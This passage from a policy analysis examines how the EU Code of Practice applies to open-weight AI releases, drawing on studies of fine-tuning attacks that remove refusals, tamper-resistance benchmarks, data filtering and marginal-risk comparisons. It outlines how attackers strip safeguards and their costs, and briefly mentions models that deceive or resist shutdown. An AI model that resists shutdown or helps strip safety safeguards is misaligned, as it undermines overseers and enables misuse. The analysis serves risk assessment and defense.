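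OpenAI designed the study around its own Preparedness Framework, and under the Code it would cover only part of what a signatory needs. It covers two of the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI left out manipulation, and also self-improvement, on the grounds that the model was nowhere near the "High" level for the latter. METR reviewed the method without running the tests, which would probably not count as an outside evaluation under Appendix 3.5, though SecureBio's part in the biology tests comes closer. METR's recommendations also had to be achievable within 14 business days, which is less time than is appropriate for most tests under the chapter. However, the AI Office would receive the thresholds that METR could not see, because a signatory's Framework must contain measurable tiers.

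The study's basic design is still the best public example of what Appendix 3.2 seems to require before an open release, but its reassuring result shouldn't be carried over to newer models. A model less capable than o3 is weak by the standards of late 2026, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach "High" capability if progress continued.

### The same model, hosted and downloadable

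The choice of version can decide the outcome, as an invented example shows. A company has a test of 100 hacking tasks. Under its Framework, a model that can solve 60 of them reaches a high risk tier, and the company may release such a model only if its safeguards keep outsiders from solving 60 with it. The company applies a safety margin of 10 tasks both when assigning the tier and when judging the safeguards, in case its testers have missed something.

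Testers first use the model as an ordinary customer would, and it completes 5 tasks and refuses most of the rest. They then spend several weeks trying to trick the hosted version, with its filters and account bans on, and it completes 35. Finally, they fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and improve its hacking, and it completes 55.

Adding the margin raises 55 to 65, so the company must treat the model as having reached the tier no matter how it is released. The remaining question is whether the safeguards keep outsiders below 60.

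| | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in ordinary use | 5 | 5 |
| Most that outsiders could achieve, according to the tests | 35 | 55 |
| The same with the safety margin | 45 | 65 |
| Limit | 60 | 60 |
| Determination | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

If the company had tested only ordinary use, both releases would have looked equally safe. If it had left out the margin, it could have published the weights, since 55 is below 60. The size of the margin can also change the decision. With a margin of 4, the total would have been 59 and the company could still have published.

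More refusal training might reduce the 35 to 20, but it would barely lower the 55. To publish the model, the company would have to lower the 55, for instance with a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. It could also publish a weaker model instead.

The hosted release is acceptable only under certain conditions. If someone steals the weights, outsiders can reach 55, so the company should state in its Model Report that its justification would fail after a theft. The company would also need new tests before letting customers fine-tune the model on its servers, because some might use fine-tuning to remove refusals.

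The score from this procedure is only part of the risk, because the signatory also estimates how probable the harm is. This matters because supporters of open models could object that the procedure judges a model by its worst user, when nearly everyone who downloads it will do something harmless. The signatory may argue that very few people would both want to misuse the model and be able to, but this is hard to demonstrate when nobody can see what people do with their copies. Attackers also don't need to be good at fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues point out that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already available online, so for most would-be attackers the difficult step is already done.

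### Who answers for a modified copy

Someone who uploads an uncensored copy of a model has arguably created a new and more dangerous product. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that person takes over the duty to assess its risks only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses one-third of the original model's training compute.

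If someone modifies a model with systemic risk and neither knows nor can estimate the compute used to train the original, the threshold for the modification is a third of 10^25 operations. Anyone whose modification exceeds the threshold becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. They must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55, but their technical documentation need only cover the modification.

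A calculation shows how far below this line the removal of safeguards falls. Take a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations,

and a third of that is 6 × 10^24. Suppose someone removes the refusals by fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens, which is about the length of a hundred novels. This takes

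6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

The threshold is 500,000 times higher, so the person would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach it by the same method.

Even an attacker like the one in OpenAI's study might use too little compute to become a provider. If an hour on an AI chip costs $2 and provides 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations, a $1 million budget buys about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly an eighth of the amount required.

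The Commission set the threshold so high because it wants people to be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. Its FAQ therefore describes cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional. A hospital that adapts an open model to its records should not have to write a Framework. Computing power is also easy to estimate, and a modification that uses a lot of it will often change what a model can do.

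But computing power is a poor measure of how much the risk changes when someone removes a model's safeguards. A tiny amount of training can make a model that refuses to help with weapons start helping, which is surely a significant change in risk. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could perhaps still treat the person responsible as a provider, although the FAQ suggests otherwise by saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third. In any case, the Act applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares an uncensored copy for free may well fall outside it, and an anonymous one would be hard to find.

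This leaves the assessment to the original provider, and the European Commission's reasoning in the guidelines supports that. The Commission justifies duties for large modifications partly on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how they would change the systemic risk. This implies that a provider can often foresee smaller modifications. The removal of refusals is among the most foreseeable, so a provider that publishes weights should include it in its own assessment.

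Modifications of intermediate size are harder to classify. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining on gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's study excluded this case. Retraining the 200-billion-parameter model above on a trillion tokens of biology would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the amount that would make a start-up a provider. The start-up would then have no duty under Article 55 to assess the new model. Nobody would have assessed the risk unless the original provider had considered such retraining before release.

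## When a safeguard is robust enough for open weights

If a provider finds a safeguard that fine-tuning does not easily remove, it may be able to publish a model that fine-tuning would otherwise make too dangerous. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's chapter is the main rule there on how well safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them. It consists of one sentence, which does not mention open weights, and a list of examples.

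### What Measure 5.1 requires

The measure requires signatories to choose appropriate safeguards, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking (using specially written requests to get around a model's refusals).

The chapter's glossary defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It also defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. That word comes just before the part about robustness, so a safeguard that works for ordinary users but fails as soon as someone attacks it is not appropriate, even if the whole industry uses it.

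The chapter does not define "sufficiently", but under Commitment 5 the safeguards are meant to ensure that the systemic risks are acceptable. A safeguard is therefore sufficiently robust if the risks stay acceptable when people attack it, even if some attacks succeed. With open weights, people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, so a developer can only hope to make this onerous.

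Only the phrase about release strategy connects the standard to open weights, and that phrase is ambiguous. The standard also mentions fine-tuning attacks, but this does not prove that the drafters had open weights in mind. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers, and those customers might attack its safeguards too.

### A stricter standard or a more lenient one

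On a strict reading, a provider that publishes its weights needs more robust safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can attack the safeguards in private for as long as they like. On a lenient reading, the provider only has to use the safeguards that are possible in an open release, such as refusal training and a published filter that users may switch on, because it cannot make users run a filter on their own computers.

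The lenient reading has some support in the text. Safeguards must be suitable, and a safeguard that cannot work is not suitable. The list of examples also includes tools that other people can use to reduce the risk, which matter most when the provider has given up control. The chapter was also clearly written with some public-weight models in mind, and a standard that no open-weight model could meet would probably have been stated explicitly.

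But most of the chapter favours the strict reading. Recital (i) requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The lenient reading would defeat that objective, because a provider could publish a dangerous model with safeguards it knows to be useless, as long as nothing better was available.

Appendix 1.3.3 supports the same conclusion, since it lists the release strategy and removable guardrails as sources of risk. If publishing the weights increases the risk, it would be strange for publication also to lower the standard for safeguards against that risk.

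Appendix 3.3 requires Signatories to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, again with fine-tuning attacks as an example, using at least state-of-the-art techniques. They must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely they are to become less effective in future. The appendix has no exception for open weights, so a provider that followed the lenient reading would have to document that its safeguards fail and then call them sufficient.

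The chapter also includes an explicit limit where a duty ends at publication, as with the security measures against theft. Commitment 5 contains no such limit and covers the model's entire lifecycle.

The strict reading is therefore more convincing, but it does not require strong safeguards for every open model. Under Appendix 3.3, the depth of testing depends on how much the acceptance determination relies on the safeguards. If a model's risks are acceptable even after testers have removed its refusals and elicited its full capabilities, the provider hardly relies on safeguards and needs little proof that they last. Such a model could be published with ordinary refusal training.

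The lenient reading is right that the choice of safeguards depends on the type of release. A company that publishes the weights has to rely on safeguards built into the weights themselves, but the remaining risk must still be acceptable. If no available safeguard achieves this for open weights, Measure 4.2 requires the company not to publish them.

### The safeguards on the list

Measure 5.1 lists eight examples of safeguards, the last of which is a general category for emerging methods. The other seven differ greatly in how well they remain effective after a model's weights are published.

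| Safeguard in the chapter | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Lasts best, because there is less dangerous knowledge in the weights to recover |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Works only if the user chooses to run the filter |
| Training the model to refuse | Stays in the weights, but a little fine-tuning can remove it |
| Staging access | Ends with publication |
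| Tools for other actors | Continue to help people who want to use them |
| Quantitative safety guarantees | Would not automatically cover modified copies |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents | Depend largely on the cooperation of whoever runs the model |

Safety tools for other actors are useful because companies that build on an open model usually want to prevent misuse. A hospital or software company that is given a good filter does not have to build its own. A provider can count on such tools to reduce accidents and casual misuse, but not to stop a determined attacker.

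The example of staged access in Measure 5.1 includes "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Withholding the weights therefore counts as a safeguard under the Code, and a provider can comply with the measure by delaying an open release, for instance to learn how people use the model. It is also the only listed safeguard that reliably prevents strangers from fine-tuning the model in private. The word "initially" suggests that the drafters expected some of these models to become open later. By the time the weights are released, the provider needs another reason to consider the risk acceptable.

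Some technical methods also fall between hosting a model and publishing it. In a split deployment, the user runs part of the model and the provider keeps the rest on its servers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the private part when it is small, and that researchers do not yet know how much harder this becomes with larger models. A provider could also tie the model to secure hardware, which few people have, or distribute it in encrypted form, which currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters. None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently.

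The chapter's example of filtering training data is removing data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. This is an odd choice, because the research suggests that filtering is much better at keeping specialised knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour.

### Refusals that are meant to resist fine-tuning

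Researchers first tried to protect open models by changing them after their main training. One well-known method from 2024, called TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for withstanding them. Early results for this and similar defences looked promising, with developers often reporting that a defence held against thousands or even tens of thousands of examples or steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.)

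These results did not hold up well when others tested the defences. Casper and colleagues put the best resistance found in such outside tests at several hundred steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two re-evaluations of TAR found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. The paper left TAR out of its own comparison partly because of these findings.

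Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test so far in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special defences. For most models, they tried nine kinds of attack and searched for the most effective settings for each. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth, so that a broken model that agrees to everything would not be mistaken for a dangerous one.

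Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR was the most effective defense, lowering the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it. However, even before any attack, the TAR model got only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. A provider would be unlikely to want to release a model this damaged, and the model would still comply with many harmful requests.

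Hossain and colleagues also showed that the result depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned left the score at 0.82 or higher. A provider that tested only the weak attack could honestly report a large improvement from a safeguard that would fail against a stronger attack.

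The state of the art in testing now includes a search over many attacks and settings, so a provider that tries one fine-tuning run and finds its model's refusals intact has probably not tested them well enough to satisfy Appendix 3.3. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release. They also note that research has concentrated on fine-tuning, although other changes, such as merging two models or compressing one, can also weaken safeguards.

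In *TamperBench*, even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A company that adapts an open model for customer service may therefore weaken the model's refusals without intending to or noticing.

The benchmark covers only defences based on refusal, and its main tests used fairly small models. Preliminary tests on two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so greater size does not seem to help. A provider today cannot reasonably describe refusal training, even when specially hardened, as robust against fine-tuning attacks on open weights.

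### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model can't reveal what it never learned, even if its refusals are removed. This is the idea behind *Deep Ignorance*, the main study of data filtering as a safeguard for open weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all the data and others on data with the text related to biological threats filtered out.

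The strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of specialised biological vocabulary, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A more selective version used a small language model to determine which suspicious documents from the final phase to keep. This version used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

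The team measured the effect mainly with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for knowledge useful in biological attacks. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, with no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects.

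The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the topic, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

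A later study suggests that more precise filtering works better still. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After token filtering, that model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost only a little ability in biology.

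Rathi and Radford's results on fine-tuning are less encouraging. They measured how much medical text a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one, and compared filtering with RMU, an "unlearning" method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a topic. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as the RMU model, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many, so by this measure document filtering was barely more durable than unlearning.

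This seems to conflict with the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. The discrepancy might arise because Rathi and Radford used smaller models and a much broader topic, and measured how well a model predicts text, while *Deep Ignorance* asked models specialist questions. Whatever the reason, a provider can't apply a figure from either study to its own model.

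The effect of size is also mixed. Filtering suppressed medical ability more strongly in larger models, but larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training. The systemic-risk category begins far above either study. By the usual estimate, each *Deep Ignorance* model took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations,

which is over 400 times below the threshold of 10^25. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss, a much more capable open model, had disappointing results, and Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on the details of the method. Developers rarely publish those details, so it is difficult to tell what went wrong.

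O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on scientific papers rewritten to contain false information about dangerous topics, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In many cases the models' test scores rose, perhaps because the false papers still made them more familiar with the subject.

### Removing knowledge from part of a model

A company has to filter the training data before training, which is expensive to repeat, and filtering leaves the company without a version of the model that can help legitimate specialists. Some researchers therefore try to gather the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model, which the company can remove before publishing the rest.

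*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this during the original training, by letting text on a chosen topic change only certain parameters. In tests with a synthetic bilingual dataset and with biology articles from Wikipedia, the method balanced removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest better than data filtering did. It also resisted adversarial fine-tuning, unlike conventional unlearning. Its main drawback is less efficient training.

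*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to finished models. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. REX adds eight new experts to each layer and trains the model to use them for hazardous topics. It also trains the original experts to work without the new ones. The company then removes the new experts, applies a light form of RMU to the remaining model, and publishes the result. It can keep the complete model for vetted users.

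The team tested REX on three open-weight models from 2026. The table gives the models' scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing yields 25%, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens that excluded life-science material.

| Model | Original | REX before | REX after | RMU before | RMU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
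| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

The RMU columns show that two of the three models recovered almost all their hazardous knowledge from training unrelated to biology. People routinely fine-tune open models for harmless purposes, so a provider could not rely on this kind of unlearning even if nobody attacked the model.

The REX columns look much better, but they don't show how well the method would withstand an attack on a published model. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the complete model with the new experts still in place, then removed those experts. Any hazardous knowledge the model relearned could therefore collect in the experts and disappear with them. The published version has no such experts, so fine-tuning it would change the parameters that remain. For RMU, by contrast, the team fine-tuned the same model that a company would publish. The comparison shows that a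 developer can continue training a REX model without bringing back much of the hazardous knowledge. Measure 5.1 concerns what strangers can do, and a provider would need to test that by attacking the published version.

REX also reduces general ability somewhat. Removing biological knowledge from Qwen3.5 lowered its score on a broad test of academic subjects from 82.4% to 77.2%, measured before fine-tuning. Across the three models, more than half the loss came from biology and health questions. Recital (f) of the European Commission's chapter encourages safeguards that reduce a risk without unduly reducing useful abilities, and gives biosecurity and biomedicine as its example. A provider could probably justify a loss of this size if the safeguard worked.

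### How much resistance is enough

A safeguard that resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning has withstood only a cheap attack. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two AI chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. The cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same fine-tuning on a 200-billion-parameter model might cost $2,000. An attacker with a budget of €1 million, like the one the chapter describes for cybersecurity, could easily afford that. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

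Data may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to obtain. This is a plausible argument for filtering, and perhaps the best one. But nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such data relates to how dangerous the resulting model is, and a single person who succeeds can share the fine-tuned weights with everyone else.

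A second way around filtering is to give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood a combination of fine-tuning and supplied text.

How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model might add little. But a capable model can explain a paper to a beginner, combine it with others and notice errors in a plan. Providers can't ignore the possibility because, under recital (b), signatories should consider the software into which people may foreseeably integrate the model, such as search tools.

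Suppose a company's limit for biology is 60 correct answers out of 100, with a safety margin of 10. Its unfiltered model gets 80. The filtered model gets 30, and 45 after the strongest fine-tuning the testers can manage. Adding the margin gives 55, which is under the limit, so the company could publish the weights. But when the testers also give the model relevant papers, it gets 70, which is over the limit even without the margin.

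The company might reply that anyone could answer many of the questions with those papers. It would then need an uplift study comparing people who have only the papers with people who also have the fine-tuned model. If the model made little difference, the company could argue that its test overstates the risk and justify a different measure in its Framework. It should not simply leave the papers out of the test.

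### What a provider could claim for each risk

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can suppress precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. Filtering is much less suited to suppressing general tendencies, such as being rude or willing to help with harmful requests, because these need no special knowledge. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, possibly because they have not learned to recognise it. The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is still a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence so far and gives a way to compare the four risks that every signatory must assess.

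| Risk | What durable safeguards could support today |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A limited claim that filtering makes specialised knowledge costly to restore, with the best evidence in biology |
| Cyber offence | No claim of resistance to a determined attack |
| Harmful manipulation | No claim |
| Loss of control | No claim |

The case is strongest for biology. A provider could claim that it filtered the training data, that its own testers could not restore the knowledge with a stated amount of fine-tuning and data, and that an attacker would therefore need considerable expertise or money. The studies above do not establish this for a new model, so the provider would have to repeat the tests at full scale. Filtering should work against chemical, radiological and nuclear risks for similar reasons, but the provider would need separate evidence.

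Cyber offence is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that can't recognise a flaw in a program can't help fix it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely connected to useful ones. REX kept scores on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test low, at 27% to 34% after fine-tuning, but such a test measures knowledge of security rather than the ability to break into a system. The fine-tuning also came before the experts were removed, as it did for biology.

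For harmful manipulation, it is hard to see what a provider would filter out. Persuasion relies on language, psychology and general knowledge, which a useful model needs anyway. A provider can train the model to refuse to write deceptive messages, but Hossain and colleagues found such refusals easy to remove.

Loss of control depends partly on a model's tendencies, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The studies above did not test whether training against these tendencies survives fine-tuning. The results for refusals give little reason for confidence, especially because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A provider could filter out documents about how developers monitor and test their models, but would have to show that a capable model can't infer the same information without them.

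Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe each safeguard, how it meets Measure 5.1 and what its limitations are. For an open-weight model, an accurate report would have to state that refusal training gives almost no protection against someone who fine-tunes the model. It could present data filtering as one reason why biological risk is acceptable, alongside evidence about attackers and the model's remaining abilities. For cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control, the provider currently has to either show that the model is weak enough to publish without relying on safeguards or keep the weights private.

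## Comparison with models that are already public

A provider whose safeguards would not survive fine-tuning can still argue that publishing its model adds little risk. If people can already download a model that is just as good at hacking, an attacker gains almost nothing from a second one. This argument concerns marginal risk rather than absolute risk, which is the total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the added risk of releasing AI openly compared with the risks from existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies.

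In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate. Catastrophes are too rare to show how likely a given model is to cause one, but testers can compare two models directly. European transport regulation similarly requires new systems to be no more dangerous than existing ones.

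### Choosing the baseline

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

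Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a large biological attack is 1% without modern AI, 3% with the models that are already public, and 3.2% once a company publishes a new one. The increase is 0.2 percentage points over the post-AI baseline (3%) and 2.2 points over the pre-AI baseline (1%). The company would prefer the 0.2-point figure, and it can reasonably argue for it because keeping its weights private would not bring the chance back down to 1%.

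But the increase is this small only if attackers would otherwise have used another model. According to Williams and colleagues, when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level, misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For instance, a famous company's release could reach people who had never heard of an obscure model with the same abilities.

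The argument is even weaker for loss of control, because each additional model adds another chance for something to go wrong. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having both roughly doubles the risk.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code allows one kind of comparison, set out in Appendix 2 of the European Commission's chapter (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website). A signatory chooses a "safe reference model" and shows that its new model adds no material risk compared with it. The signatory does this separately for each systemic risk, so a model may qualify for one risk but not another.

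The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The signatory has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

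The new model must also meet three:

1. After identifying the risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario.
2. The new model's scores on light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The signatory may disregard a minor increase that does not materially increase the risk.
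3. There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The signatory must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

The chapter assumes that a signatory has sufficient visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. This makes a rival's closed model very difficult to use for comparison. A rival's open-weight model is more promising, but downloading the weights does not reveal everything about how the rival trained it.

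The first condition for the reference model excludes many rivals' models too. A signatory can't use a model published after July 2025 as a reference if the company behind it never sent the AI Office a Model Report, even if millions of people have downloaded the model. Under Appendix 2, a signatory therefore has to show that its model is no riskier than one whose risks are acceptable, and can't instead argue that a competitor has already released something equally dangerous.

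A model that qualifies still needs an acceptance determination and a Model Report, which must justify the comparison. The main exemptions are from outside scrutiny. For the risk in question, the provider does not have to arrange independent testing before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It also does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report updates otherwise required for its most capable models.

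### Two models with the same scores

For example, a company that wants to publish a new open-weight model might use one of its older open-weight models, which has been through the full assessment, as the reference. The company would add 2 points to the new model's scores to allow for uncertainty.

| Benchmark | Older model | New model | New model with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capabilities | 70 | 68 | 70 |
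| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| Hacking | 40 | 47 | 49 |

The new model can qualify for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if it also meets the other conditions. It probably can't qualify for cyber offence, because the company would have to show that a clear rise in hacking ability does not materially increase the risk. Independent evaluators would therefore have to test its hacking ability before release.

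If the older model belonged to a rival, the company would know less about it and might need a 5-point margin. The new model's score of 50 on weapons knowledge would count as 55, and the model would no longer qualify for that risk either. The company also can't improve its chances by testing a version that refuses to answer, because the benchmarks must meet the chapter's usual standards for testing, which include elicitation.

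Now suppose that the new model scores only 38 on hacking, but the older model was available only through the company's hosted service. With the margin, every score is equal to or lower than the older model's, yet the release could be much more dangerous because anyone could fine-tune the new model in private, without the filters and account bans that protected the older one. This is arguably a materially different risk scenario, and the loss of working safeguards is a known difference that could increase the risk. METR's template for a Framework explicitly adds "deployment differences" to the things a developer must compare. The Code's own list does not contain that phrase, but its conditions seem broad enough to cover such differences.

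The new model could still qualify in some cases. For example, publication might not add a material risk if the company had accepted the hosted model's risks based on tests without safeguards, including fine-tuning by its own testers. The company would have to show this with those tests, because the benchmark scores alone would not be enough.

Companies do consider publishing the weights of models they have been hosting. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta has not signed the Code, but its own *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example of a change that calls for an updated risk report.

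### The exemption from security measures

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. A thief would have little reason to steal a model when a better one is free.

This comparison is much easier to use than Appendix 2. The downloadable model can come from any company, including one that has not signed the Code, and nobody needs to have judged it safe. However, the signatory's model must be inferior to it, so a model that equals the best open-weight model is not exempt.

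The chapter does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. A signatory's model might be worse than an open-weight model at most things but better at biology. The chapter has to be read in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so a provider should probably compare each dangerous capability separately and protect a model that leads in any of them. Read literally, however, "capabilities" could mean overall ability, in which case the exemption would apply to the model in this example.

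Unless a model is exempt, its provider must protect the weights until they are publicly available for download or securely deleted. A provider that offers a model through a hosted service for three months before publishing the weights must therefore protect them during those months.

Commitment 6 may still cover a model's other versions after one is published, since the glossary treats each version separately when the commitment compares models. For example, a company might publish a model without its specialised biological knowledge and keep the complete version for vetted researchers. It should arguably keep protecting the complete version, because a thief would gain abilities that the published weights do not provide.

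### Using the argument to accept a risk

Appendix 2 and Commitment 6 reduce a provider's other duties but do not make a risk acceptable. It is less certain whether a provider can use marginal risk in the acceptance determination. Williams and colleagues, who include one of the vice-chairs for the Code's drafting, find that comparison with open models seems permissible for security but that its role in safety decisions is unclear.

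Some of the text supports comparing a model with those already public. Measure 3.1 lists market analyses, for example of what other models can do, among the ways to gather information about a risk, and the provider must consider this information in its determination. The chapter also describes weapons and cyber risks partly in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". If earlier models have already lowered those barriers, a provider could argue that its own model lowers them very little.

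But risk tiers depend on what the model itself can do. A model that can solve eight-hour hacking challenges reaches METR's sample tier no matter how many other models can solve them. The provider must also show that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and a model can contribute to an attack even if the attacker could have used a different one. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the same disease. Each mine's operator could claim that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all the operators liable. Liability law does not determine what the Code means, but the example shows why someone can be responsible for contributing to harm that would have happened anyway.

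On the more convincing reading, a provider may use comparison with public models as evidence of how likely harm is, but not in place of a limit on risk. For example, it could lower its risk estimate by presenting evidence that attackers prefer other models. If the estimate still exceeded its limit, the existence of equally dangerous models would not make the risk acceptable. A provider might try to write marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to that from existing models, into the limit itself, since Measure 4.1 lets tiers incorporate risk estimates. It would then have to justify to the AI Office why a small addition to a large risk is acceptable.

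Several developers have put comparisons of this kind in their policies. Williams and colleagues collected these examples in October 2025:

| Developer | Role of other models in the policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards in a similar case, because its own added risk would be small |
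| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers whether a model helps materially more than public research and existing tools |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without it |

OpenAI's clause also requires the company to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition would be hard to meet if both models were open-weight, because users could remove the refusals from both.

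Meta's test was the most permissive for open releases. Once one model made a threat scenario possible, an equally dangerous second model could not count as critical, because the scenario could occur without it. In the second version of Meta's policy, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta still compares each model with similar ones from inside and outside the company, but a model can now reach the threshold even if other models could also help.

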